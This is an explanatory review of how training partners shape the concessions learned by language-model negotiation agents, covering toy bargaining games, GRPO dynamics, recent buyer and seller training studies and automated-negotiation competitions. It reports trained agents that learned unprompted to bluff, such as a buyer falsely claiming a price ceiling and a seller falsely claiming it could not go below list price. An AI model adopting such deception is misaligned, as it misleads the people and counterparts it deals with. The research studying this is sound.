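# Opponent populations and curricula for training agents that concede appropriately

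## How training partners shape the concessions an agent learns

In bargaining, two parties divide a gain that they get only if they agree on how to divide it. If a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, a trade creates $40 of value. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price they agree on determines how much each gains. Language models increasingly bargain for people who are buying, selling or arranging meetings. Researchers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model bargains thousands of times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it more reward. Its training partners may be people, scripts, other models or copies of itself, and their habits largely determine when it learns to hold out and when it learns to concede.

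The $60 and the $100 are reservation prices, the worst prices the parties can accept without being worse off than with no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) write b for the buyer's reservation price and s for the seller's in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. At a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s, so the two gains always add up to b − s, the surplus. Each side knows only its own reservation price, so neither can be sure there is a surplus. If b is below s, no price suits both, and the right outcome is to walk away. A deadlock, by contrast, is a negotiation that ends without agreement even though both sides could have gained. Parties avoid deadlock by making concessions. A concession is a move to terms worse for oneself than one's previous demand, such as a seller lowering the asking price from $95 to $85.

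Models can err by conceding too readily or too little. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading general-purpose models routinely abandon a contested position after slight resistance, and attributed this to training that rewards agreeable, helpful conversation. Refusing to concede does not solve the problem. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, and the model that took the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened far from its reservation price and then conceded in measured steps. Among buyers, the most accommodating style went with the smallest share and the fewest deals. Five models are a small sample for a general rule about style, but the result is evidence against the idea that an agent must always give up surplus to reach agreement.

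The right concessions depend on the partner. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing each move based on what has happened so far, and the best response to a partner, or to a mixture of partners, is the policy that earns the most against it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that no single policy is a best response to every partner in either a buyer–seller game or a resource-swapping game. The proof considers every conceivable partner, including very odd ones, but the researchers found the same problem with ordinary partners. When they set seven prompted styles against one another, including cunning, desperate and fairness-minded ones, none was best against all the others.

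The standard for conceding appropriately therefore has to be more modest than doing best against every partner. The agent should reach agreement with varied partners, including ones it has never met, whenever a deal is possible, and no partner should gain by pretending it will never give way. These two requirements conflict, as a small example shows.

### Ten units and two kinds of partner

An agent and a partner have ten units to split, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Soft partners will accept 3 units, leaving the agent 7, while tough partners insist on 7, leaving it 3. The agent cannot tell in advance which kind it faces. It trains against a pool of partners in which the share of tough ones is q.

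Suppose first that the agent can make one demand and never move from it, and that a share q of its partners are tough. If it demands 7, soft partners accept and tough ones refuse, so it earns 7(1 − q) on average. If it demands 3, everybody accepts and it earns 3. The two demands earn the same when q = 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The best fixed demand is 7 when q is lower than that and 3 when it is higher. For example, demanding 7 earns an average of 3.5 in a pool that is half tough, but only 2.8 in a pool that is 60 per cent tough. A shift of ten percentage points therefore changes the demand the agent learns from 7 to 3, although in both pools it has learned the demand that earns the most on average.

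The harm appears when the partners change. The agent trained in the half-tough pool deadlocks every time in a market where everyone is tough, and earns nothing. The other agent takes 3 from soft partners when it could have had 7. Each has learned a rigid demand policy, which means it makes the same demand whatever the counterpart or situation.

The obvious fix is to let the agent lower its demand. It opens at 7 and drops to 3 if the partner refuses. To account for the delay, an agreement in the second round is worth 0.9 of its face value. The agent still gets 7 from soft partners but 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from tough ones, so it averages 7(1 − q) + 2.7q, where q is the share of tough partners. At q = 0.5 that is 4.85, only 0.15 less than the agent would earn if it knew each partner's type beforehand. The flexible policy beats a fixed demand of 7 whenever the pool includes any tough partners, and it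 beats a fixed demand of 3 until tough partners make up about 93 per cent of the pool.

All this assumes that soft partners keep accepting the opening demand. A soft partner that accepts gets 3. If it refuses once, the agent lowers its demand to 3 and the partner gets 7 a round later, which is worth 6.3 after the delay. Any soft partner that can learn will therefore learn to refuse. Every partner then refuses the opening demand, so the agent drops to 3 every time and earns 2.7, less than it would earn with either of the rigid demands it was meant to improve on.

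| Agent's policy | With a soft partner | With a tough partner | Half of each | Half of each, once soft partners have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 7, never move | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Demand 3, never move | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open at 7, drop to 3 if refused | 7 | 2.7 | 4.85 | 2.7 |

Between the last two columns the flexible policy falls from first place to last. An agent that never moves from 7 is safe from bluffers, because refusing it wins them nothing, but it deadlocks with every tough partner. The flexible agent agrees with everyone, and every soft partner can exploit it. Its exploitability, the amount a partner can gain at its expense by adapting to its policy, is 6.3 − 3 = 3.3 units. Oddly enough, the agent that always asks for 3 meets both parts of the standard: it never deadlocks, and it has already given away all that a bluffer could hope to win. Agreement rates and resistance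 to bluffing therefore mean little until one also knows what the agent earned. (There are policies outside the table, such as conceding only some of the time, so that a bluffer risks losing the deal.)

The mix of partners in the training pool determines how much the agent learns to demand. If the pool contains no bluffers, the agent has no occasion to learn to resist them, because the exploitable policy earns the highest reward of the three against honest soft partners. The training score therefore doesn't show that the policy is exploitable.

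Bluffing partners are a realistic concern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on a reward that rose as the price fell, with penalties for exceeding its budget or breaking the format rules. In one negotiation the buyer had $56 to spend, opened at $10, climbed to $30 and told the seller it could go no higher. The seller gave in. Nobody had instructed the model to bluff, so an agent that learns from reward alone may well become a partner that other agents need protection from.

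A natural response is to train the agent to work out what kind of partner it faces. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a small language model trained to do this in price bargaining, where each side has one of three private "personas": Patient (slow to concede and ready to walk away), Balanced, or Urgent (quick to concede to get a deal). The model guesses the other side's persona from the conversation, then uses the guess to choose its move. On a scale where 0 is the model's worst acceptable price and 1 is its target, it earned 0.009 as a buyer when the experimenters gave it a random guess, 0.160 with its own guesses, and 0.197 when they told it the true persona. As a seller it gained much less from guessing, earning 0.429 with its own guesses and 0.406 with random ones. Identifying the partner's persona therefore helped, at least for the buyer. But the experimenters assigned these personas by prompt,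 and the opponent in this comparison had not been trained to disguise its own. A partner that benefited from seeming Patient would supply false evidence, and the better the agent responded to evidence, the more the partner would gain from deceiving it.

### Pretending to be obstinate

The argument about bluffing comes from economics. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) took the standard model of two parties exchanging offers and added a small chance that either is obstinate, meaning that it always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Rational parties then have a reason to imitate obstinate ones. Each picks an obstinate demand at the start and sticks to it, because the first to drop its demand reveals that it is rational and then gives in almost at once to an opponent who may still be obstinate. The result is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both parties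 and each gives in at some random moment. The longer a party has held out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, until after a definite time only obstinate parties are left and concessions stop.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006) gives the rate at which party i concedes as λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1), where αᵢ and αⱼ are the shares the two sides demand and rⱼ is the rate at which the other side discounts the future. If both demand 7 of the ten units and discount at 10 per cent a period, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.075, or roughly a 7.5 per cent chance per period. If each also has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, the standoff can last about 61 periods. A rational party expects 3 units, exactly what it would have had by conceding at the outset, and the rest is lost to delay. But Abreu and Gul show that with a rich enough variety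 of obstinate types on both sides, delay disappears as such types become very rare, and the more patient party gets the larger share.

People behave at least roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) put obstinate types into laboratory bargaining games and found that human subjects mimicked those types. This complicates the design of a training pool, because the tough partners that teach an agent to concede also make feigned toughness believable. An agent that knew all its partners were soft could ignore a refusal and repeat its demand.

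### Four tests that can disagree

An agent's training reward measures how well it does with the partners it trained on. Researchers use four kinds of test to learn more, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Papers use "self-play" both for an agent facing a copy of itself and for an agent facing the partner it trained with. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs face each other. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) presents both in one square table, where the entry in row i and column j is the score when the agent from run i takes the first seat and the agent from run j takes the second. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score (here, with the partner from the same run), and the average of all other entries is the cross-play score. A large gap between them means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed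 during training. Bargaining conventions can easily produce such a gap. Suppose that in one run the opener learns to demand 7 and the responder to accept 3, while in another the opener learns to ask for 3 and the responder to insist on 7. Partners from the same run always agree, but the first run's opener and the second run's responder deadlock because both demand 7.

Wolski and colleagues tested how well separate runs of the same code stand in for agents built by different people. They trained 176 agents from 22 variants of one method and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Agents scored about the same on average with partners from other runs of their own variant (4.89) as with partners from other variants (4.85). This supports using separate runs as a substitute, but only for one method in one cooperative game, where both players share a reward. The result may not hold for bargaining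 agents, which do not share a reward and whose builders may want different things.

An agent's results in self-play can also differ from its results against others because the two measure different things. In *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of social games for language models, GPT-5-mini playing the werewolves, a hidden minority among villagers, won 89 per cent of games against other models and 37 per cent against itself. Both figures are valid, since a model that is good at hiding may be just as good at finding hidden players, and in self-play it must hide from copies of itself. Similarly, an agent may split evenly with its own copy because two opposite habits cancel out, though either habit would do badly with a stranger.

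An agent's test results depend heavily on the choice of held-out counterpart, meaning a test partner it did not meet in training. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained earned a reward of 0.766, as a share of the available surplus, when it bargained over new products with the seller model from its training. With an unfamiliar and stronger seller, it earned 0.408, and its rate of agreement fell from 92 to 75 per cent. When its usual seller model was instructed to refuse nearly every offer, it earned 0.117. Untrained models did worse in all three conditions, so the training clearly helped, but any one of these scores alone would be misleading.

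A partner held out of training may still resemble the training partners. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two of OpenAI's GPT models and tested them on two buyers outside the training pool, a later GPT model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One version of their smallest seller, trained with unusually large learning steps, improved by 0.050 over its untrained state on average across the two buyers. That average hid a large gap: the seller scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, compared with a difference of 0.032 to 0.079 for other versions of the same seller. With only one buyer per family, they could not tell whether the family or the individual model was responsible.

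*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a cooperative control task, across 96,000 episodes. All the test partners were new to the agents, but for two of the four training methods, the results still depended on whether the same procedure had produced both the test and training partners. A claim about held-out partners therefore needs to specify whether only the individual partners were new or whether the procedure that produced them was new too.

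An exploiter is an agent trained only to earn as much as possible against one frozen agent. It therefore looks for that agent's weaknesses, whereas ordinary held-out partners are unfamiliar to the agent but don't look for weaknesses. Against the flexible bargainer in the ten-unit example, an exploiter has to refuse only once, by chance, to discover that refusing earns it 6.3 instead of 3. Failing to find a weakness is weaker evidence than finding one, because a longer or better search might have succeeded.

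*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies a related idea to poker. Its agent learns to profit from a range of flawed opponents by using its memory of earlier hands to recognise each one's mistakes, and it also made gains against hand-written opponents outside its training set. In poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so being impossible to exploit is a respectable result. In bargaining, an agent may be impossible to exploit simply because it never concedes. The fixed demand of 7 passes an exploiter test but fails against a tough held-out partner or a copy of itself. The flexible policy does well with unfamiliar partners who are honest but fails badly against an exploiter.

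### How group-relative training turns rewards into habits

Many of the recent experiments with language models use the same learning rule, group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the rule scores each attempt against the others in the group. As He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set it out, the score or "advantage" of attempt i is

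Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of that attempt, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, so that the division never fails). Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, every rᵢ − μ is zero and the group teaches nothing. In mathematics training, where answers are simply right or wrong, He and colleagues found this in 28 to 45 per cent of training batches.

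In bargaining, the danger is that deadlock stops the agent from learning to concede. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts against a tough partner in the ten-unit game. If it demands 7 every time, every attempt earns 0 and has an advantage of 0, so training doesn't change the demand, however many tough partners the pool contains. A rigid demand can therefore persist merely because the agent has stopped trying anything else. If the agent happens to ask for 3 in one of the eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.99. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, which is enough for the agent to start learning to concede.

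Dividing by σ also removes the difference in stakes between partners. Asking for 3 instead of 7 gains the agent 3 units with a tough partner and loses it 4 with a soft one. But suppose that, in eight attempts against a soft partner, seven ask for 7 and one asks for 3. The attempt asking for 3 gets −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each, the same values as in the tough case with the signs reversed. If each group of attempts faces one kind of partner, as happens when the designer ties a fixed partner to each scenario, the pushes towards 3 and towards 7 therefore balance at q = 1/2 instead of 4/7. In a pool that is 55 per cent tough, always asking for 7 earns 3.15 on average and always asking for 3 earns 3, yet training would still drift towards 3.

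## Training against one fixed counterpart or a copy of oneself

The simplest training pool contains a single fixed partner. It takes little compute to run, and because the partner does not learn, any rise in reward must come from the agent. But the agent encounters only one example of how a counterpart responds to pressure, and it gets no evidence during training that others may respond differently.

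In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a negotiation agent against a fixed copy of itself. Two players divided books, hats and balls that each valued differently, and neither scored any points if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to improve one copy while it bargained with another. They called this self-play, but they froze the second copy because the agents drifted away from human language when both were updated.

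The trained agent scored 7.1 points out of 10 and closed 90 per cent of its deals against that frozen partner, but scored 4.3 and closed 67 per cent against people. The plain imitator, which had never been trained to win, did better with people, scoring 4.7 and closing 77 per cent. A stronger version of the trained agent, which simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, closed 94 per cent of deals with the frozen partner and 57 per cent with people. Lewis and colleagues attributed the gap to agents that kept rephrasing the same demand. This worked on the frozen model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agents had learned something close to a rigid demand policy, which could not be detected from their scores against the training partner.

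### A buyer with one seller

Researchers still use the same design with today's far more capable language models. The best-documented recent case is the buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained in April 2026. Buyer and seller both start as the same open-weight model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and only the buyer learns. They bargain over real Amazon listings, 802 in training and another 128 in testing, and the buyer can send at most six messages. In each of 60 training iterations, the buyer bargains over 64 products, eight times each, and GRPO compares the eight attempts at the same product. That comes to about 30,000 negotiations, all with one seller. The researchers call the seller "regulated" because their software intercepts any reply that would make it sell below cost, so the buyer cannot profit from a seller that agrees to a loss by mistake.

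If the two agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. When a deal is possible, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. Take the bottle of cologne from the negotiation in which the trained buyer bluffed its way to a price of $30. The budget was $56 and the cost $23.24, so the surplus was $32.76 and the buyer's reward was 26/32.76, or 0.79. The untrained model, bargaining over the same bottle, opened at $50, then offered $56 and announced that this was its maximum. It earned 0.

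The buyer earns 0 if the negotiation ends without a deal, whether one side quits or the turns run out. An offer above the budget, or a reply in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. For some products, the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, so any deal would earn a negative reward and the buyer does best to walk away.

Under this reward, a deadlock is no worse for the buyer than paying its whole budget. A buyer that doubles its share of the surplus earns more reward overall as long as it loses fewer than half its deals. This explains much of what happened next.

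Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. In the first dozen iterations the buyer became greedy, and its opening offers fell steeply from close to its budget. Between iterations 12 and 20 the offers reached a low point and the seller kept refusing. The deal rate sank to its lowest level of the run, negotiations dragged on, and the reward stopped rising because a few very cheap purchases only just made up for the many negotiations that earned nothing. From iteration 20 to 30 the buyer raised its opening offers a little and the deals returned. It then became aggressive again and lowered its opening offers, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in agreement.

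Group-relative training can produce this recovery from deadlock as long as some of the eight attempts at a product still end in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, meaning that the buyer had learned to keep the seller talking and wear it down with words. A simpler explanation also fits. The seller never changed, and 30,000 negotiations are plenty for learning how low a price it will eventually take and in how many steps to approach it. In the cologne example, the seller answered the $10 opening by saying it could not go below $30, and the buyer paid $30. The researchers report no test in which the buyer made the same offers without the arguments, so it is unclear how much the arguments contributed.

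### Well-judged concession or profitable stubbornness

The researchers tested the trained buyer on new products with five sellers. They also tested models without this training as buyers, and the strongest was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to high.

| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training seller | 0.766 | 92% | 0.402 | 92% |
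| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75% | 0.182 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 77% | 0.380 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 0.126 or 0.227 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | −0.001 or 0.026 | 7% |

(For the last two sellers, Liu and colleagues give two different rewards for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer is ahead on either figure.)

The buyer probably missed very few possible deals with the seller it trained against. Four quite different buyers all closed deals on between 91 and 92 per cent of products, which suggests that most of the remaining products had no price acceptable to both sides.

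The GPT-5.4 seller is the most informative test because it is a different and stronger model. Against it, the trained buyer earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer, but closed 75 per cent of negotiations compared with 91 per cent. This means that at least 16 in every 100 negotiations ended in deadlock when a more accommodating buyer could have reached a deal. Dividing reward by deal rate gives the share of the surplus that each buyer took when it reached a deal, about 0.54 for the trained buyer and 0.20 for the GPT-5.4 buyer. Averaged over all negotiations, the seller kept about 0.34 of the surplus against the trained buyer and 0.73 against the GPT-5.4 buyer, so a seller with other customers would have good reason to avoid the trained buyer.

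This buyer pays more when it has to, so it is certainly not making one fixed demand. Its share per closed deal was 0.84 with the training seller, 0.54 with the GPT-5.4 seller and roughly 0.3 with the unyielding seller. It also closed 40 per cent of negotiations with the unyielding seller, compared with 7 per cent for the supposedly softer GPT-5.4 buyer. These results are hard to reconcile with the rigidity that Lewis and colleagues saw.

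The results against the three hostile sellers are weaker evidence than they appear, though, because each seller is the same model the buyer trained against, with a short paragraph of extra instructions, for instance to refuse almost every offer and praise its own position. The buyer had practised against that model thousands of times, so its advantage with the unyielding seller may partly reflect familiarity with how the model behaves under pressure.

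The deals the trained buyer lost to the GPT-5.4 seller could be errors or a reasonable sacrifice for better terms. Telling which requires knowing the most that any buyer could have earned from that seller. A buyer trained directly against GPT-5.4 would provide an estimate, but nobody has trained one. If it earned 0.42, the original buyer's 0.408 would be close to the best possible, and the lost deals would be worth losing. If it earned 0.6, the original buyer would be applying a habit it had picked up from a softer seller.

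The five sellers had learned nothing about this buyer, so although they could be stubborn or rude, they could not discover what it gives in to.

### A seller trained on that buyer

In a follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that could make such discoveries, using frozen copies of the same buyer as its counterparts. In each negotiation, the seller has one item and faces three copies with budgets of around 50, 70 and 110 per cent of the list price. It does not know which copy has which budget, and it can send seven messages in total. Its reward is the share of the gap between its cost and the list price that it captures. It gets 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking the rules, including the rule against selling below cost.

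This comes close to an exploiter test. After training against this buyer, the seller earned 0.580, closed 83 per cent of negotiations and captured 70 per cent of the gap between cost and list price when it sold. Against the same buyer, the best untrained seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, earned 0.123, closed 68 per cent and captured 18 per cent.

One negotiation over a stroller accessory shows how. The list price was $34.99, the seller's cost was $18.75, and the richest buyer could pay up to $38.37. The seller falsely told each buyer in turn that it could not go below the list price. The richest buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The buyer had conceded $22 to a seller that only repeated its list price, and it kept 30 per cent of the surplus. A learning opponent had found the same weakness that the flexible bargainer has in the ten-unit example.

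The seller gained from choosing its customer as well as from bargaining hard. It sold to the richest buyer in 99.5 per cent of its deals, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-5.1. The software also forced every buyer to open at between 25 and 30 per cent of the list price. Pairing one trained seller with one buyer, and letting the buyer choose its own opening offer, would measure the buyer's exploitability without these two effects.

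The seller also learned its skills in a different order. It first stopped offering to sell below cost, then learned to close more deals at barely profitable prices, and began to push the price up only after about 30 of its 72 training steps. The buyer had learned to make extreme offers first, which led to deadlock. One likely reason for the difference is that the buyer's partner was an untrained seller, which rewarded low offers at once. The seller faced a buyer already trained to haggle, so it could gain little from price until it had learned which buyer could pay. The two studies also differ in the role trained and the learning rule, so the comparison is only suggestive.

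The multi-buyer study then tested the seller in a different market, with five buyers, nine messages and freely chosen opening bids. The seller still earned the most, 0.540 against 0.400 for GPT-5.1. However, it failed to sell in 29 per cent of negotiations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.1. The researchers describe this as selectivity, but the seller had one item and five potential customers, and many of the failures were deadlocks that a lower price would have avoided. The "diverse" buyers in this test all came from three points, ten iterations apart, in a single buyer's training run, so they were less diverse than the name implies. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the approach to several products at once, and its 30-billion-parameter seller also kept its advantage when buyers behaved in new ways.

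### Smaller models and other games

Two further studies help to separate the habit of demanding more from the skill of knowing when to stop.

Hua and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six games with a recipe they call SocialRL. In a game where the model bought goods from a seller, training raised its average share of the surplus from 0.174 to 0.838, and the proportion of its opening offers below its target price rose from 3 to 78 per cent. A buyer that opens low can still concede too soon or too late, so the opening offers don't show how well the model times its concessions.

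In a price-haggling game based on Craigslist listings, reinforcement learning alone failed to improve the small model. It almost never opened with an aggressively low offer, so it never learned that doing so would get a better price. Hua and colleagues had to train it on examples first. A habit of giving in can therefore survive training, just as a rigid demand can. The 30-billion-parameter buyer, by contrast, was making very low offers within a dozen iterations.

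The researchers then tested each trained model on the other five games. Training to buy goods raised the average score in the Craigslist game from 0.318 to 0.502, but lowered it from 0.479 to 0.371 in a job negotiation over salary, holidays and three other terms. In the price games one side's gain is the other's loss, and holding firm on the price is most of the skill. In the job negotiation both sides gain by conceding on what they care about least, and a model that has learned only to hold firm will miss those trades. Training on scheduling meetings lowered both scores, to 0.167 in the Craigslist game and 0.311 in the job negotiation. How firm an agent should be evidently depends on the game as well as the partner.

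Tabacof and Joglekar looked more directly at concessions. Their sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms, and each seller's reward was its own score for the final contract, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no contract. (Small penalties for formatting errors and long negotiations also applied.) Even the worst contract therefore scored higher than no contract. Suppose a seller can accept a contract worth 0.5 for certain or hold out for one worth 0.8. If a failed deal earns 0, holding out has the higher expected reward when it succeeds more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If failure earns −0.3, that threshold rises to about 73 per cent. The penalty therefore pushes the seller towards conceding, but the seller cannot learn from it which partners need a concession.

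They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma model, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and scored them with the two held-out buyers. At the same low learning rate, the gain over the untrained model rose from almost nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate helped at every size in comparisons from early in training. Model size still mattered, since the smallest seller scored 0.460 after training at the higher rate, below the untrained 12-billion-parameter model's 0.525.

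The two largest sellers trained at the higher rate usually opened by proposing specific terms, which the untrained models rarely did. The sellers would have scored 0.741 and 0.757 if the buyers had accepted those openings, but the final deals scored about 0.13 lower, roughly an eighth of the scale. The sellers thus opened high and then gave ground to buyers they had not encountered before, which looks more like measured concession than a fixed demand. However, Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results, and they cannot say whether the high openings caused the better scores. When they tested the sellers on used cars, a kind of product absent from training, only two of the eight gains were distinguishable from zero.

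### One policy on both sides

All these partners stayed frozen. In true self-play, the partner is the agent itself, so it improves as the agent does. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tried both designs on the same task with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which makes them easy to compare.

In each round, the buyer and the seller simultaneously send a message and name a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price is always above the seller's, so every failure to trade is a deadlock. The experimenters varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price. The agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal.

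They first trained one side against a fixed, untrained opponent. The trained buyer moved prices in its favour by about 0.45 of the surplus, and the trained seller moved them by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the learning rule. The more aggressive seller, trained with a relative of GRPO called CISPO, charged an average price slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. The untrained buyer, which had kept 63 per cent of the surplus against an untrained seller, therefore lost money on average. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points. Such a high price works only against a partner that will agree to a loss. Liu and colleagues blocked loss-making replies by their fixed seller, but the fixed buyer here had no such protection, and the trained seller learned to exploit it.

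Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a single policy to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices drifted in the seller's favour, even though the policy spent as much time buying as selling. When neither side knew the other's reservation price, the average price rose by 0.15 of the surplus under GRPO and by 0.23 under CISPO, compared with the untrained model playing itself. The trained policy also closed fewer deals.

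The lost deals reduced total welfare, the share of the available surplus that the two sides obtain between them. The researchers put the loss from self-play at up to 0.14. But in their more detailed figures for the case where neither side knows the other's limit, the 0.14 loss occurs when the trained policy sells to an untrained buyer, and the loss is 0.08 when the policy plays itself. When only the buyer knew both prices, the CISPO policy playing itself gained 0.15 as seller and lost 0.22 as buyer, a net loss of 0.07.

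The reward does not favour an even split. In the ten-unit game, demanding 7 and accepting 3 are best responses to each other, and so are the two sides of every other split. Self-play can settle on any of these, and a small early lean towards one side can reinforce itself. After training, the shared policy moved prices against an untrained opponent two to three times as far when it was selling as when it was buying. As a buyer, it still did slightly better than an untrained one, pushing the price down by up to 0.12 of the surplus. Its losses as a buyer in self-play therefore came from meeting a much stronger seller, not from becoming a worse buyer in general.

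The model trained by self-play was tested only against itself and the model it started from, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do with a partner that had learned a different split. One negotiation over five kilograms of salt illustrates the risk. The buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The untrained pair agreed on $5.84 in the first round. After self-play, the seller opened at $7.00 and the pair settled on $6.50 in the second round, which was above the buyer's limit. Both pairs made much the same polite remarks about finding a fair price, but the offers were more aggressive after self-play.

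## Hand-written opponent pools and rival agents in automated negotiation

Training against several partners that behave differently is an obvious remedy for habits learned from a single partner. Researchers in automated negotiation had many such partners long before language models could negotiate. Their agents are programs that exchange structured offers, such as a price or a list of contract terms, without conversation. A researcher can make one of these agents tougher or softer by changing one number.

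### Toughness as a formula

The standard formula comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, who designed agents to bargain over services within a British Telecom business process. Their time-dependent tactics set each offer by the clock. Let t be the fraction of the available time that has passed. An agent that opens at its ideal price has by then moved a fraction

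t^(1/β)

of the way from that price to its reservation price. (The full version adds a constant for agents that open part of the way along.) The number β sets the toughness. Agents with β below 1, known as Boulware agents, hold their price until late and then give way quickly. Agents with β above 1, known as Conceders, give most of their ground early.

Suppose the bicycle seller from the first example opens at $100 and can go down to $60.

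| β | Conceded at half time | Asking price | Conceded with a tenth of the time left | Asking price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Boulware) | 3% | $98.75 | 59% | $76.38 |
| 1 (linear) | 50% | $80.00 | 90% | $64.00 |
| 2 (Conceder) | 71% | $71.72 | 95% | $62.05 |

All three sellers reach $60 at the deadline, whatever the buyer does. They differ only in when they concede, so if there is no penalty for delay, the best response to each of them is to wait and buy at the last moment. A training pool with fifty values of β would look varied, but an agent trained on it could still learn only to wait, and it would then fail against a partner that was also waiting.

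Faratin and colleagues also defined imitative tactics, in which an agent answers each concession with one of similar size, measured in money or as a percentage. They recommended these tactics as protection against exploitation. An agent gains nothing by waiting when its opponent is an imitator, so a pool needs some imitators if the agent is to learn that conceding can lead its opponent to concede too.

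However, no fixed mixture of opponents settles how an agent should concede. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, de Jonge (2022) points out that the best policy against time-dependent partners is to predict how much they will concede and hold out for that. But once everyone adapts in this way, the best response is to be stubborn, as it was against the flexible policy in the ten-unit game.

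### Opponents from a yearly competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has produced a much larger stock of partners since 2010. Entrants submit programs that negotiate with one another in a range of scenarios. A typical scenario has several issues to settle, and each agent has a private scoring function that rates every possible deal from 0 to 1. If the agents reach no deal before the deadline, each gets a fixed fallback score. The organisers have usually ranked entrants by average score.

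These agents are attractive for a training pool because many different people wrote them. But those people were trying to win a contest that rewards individual gain, so hard bargainers are probably over-represented.

In a Leiden doctoral thesis, *Learning in automated negotiation* (2025), Renting tried several ways of learning from such opponents. One was to write a flexible strategy by hand and let software tune its settings across many opponents and scenarios. In a tournament against past competitors, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020) found that the tuned agent earned 5.1 per cent more than the next best. Without the tuned agent, the winning margin would have been 0.01 per cent. Another approach was to build a portfolio of strategies and learn which to use in each negotiation.

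The third method was reinforcement learning, where a wider pool of opponents made the agent perform worse. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on randomly generated scenarios with 200 to 1,000 possible deals and a limit of 40 rounds. The first pool held four simple opponents: a Boulware agent, a linear agent, a Conceder, and an agent that made random offers and accepted anything worth more than 0.6. The trained agent did well against all four in scenarios it had never seen. The researchers then repeated the training with the 2022 competition agents added to the pool. The new agent scored much lower against every opponent, including the four simple ones.

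Renting and colleagues suspect that the agent could not tell its partners apart. It saw the latest offers, how often each side had proposed each term, and the time remaining, but not the order of the offers. An agent that cannot recognise a soft partner has to treat it like the average member of the pool, so adding tough partners can worsen its results with soft ones. The competition agents also tended to play chicken, refusing to concede until the deadline was close. To learn to win at this, an agent must refuse many times with no apparent benefit before it reaches the one move that matters, and random trial and error seldom gets that far.

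The thesis concludes that all three methods transfer to opponents and scenarios not used in training. However, the published reinforcement-learning experiments tested the agent in new scenarios against the same opponents it had trained with, so the evidence for transfer to new opponents comes mainly from the other two methods.

Renting is also sceptical of average score, the usual measure of success, because it depends on who else is in the tournament. Some results are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Adding a strong new agent to a benchmark therefore changes which strategies score well, but doesn't necessarily make the benchmark a better test. Even the top agent in one of the thesis's tournaments ended about 11 per cent of its negotiations without a deal. Renting sees no simple solution, since other agents could exploit those built to raise the joint gain.

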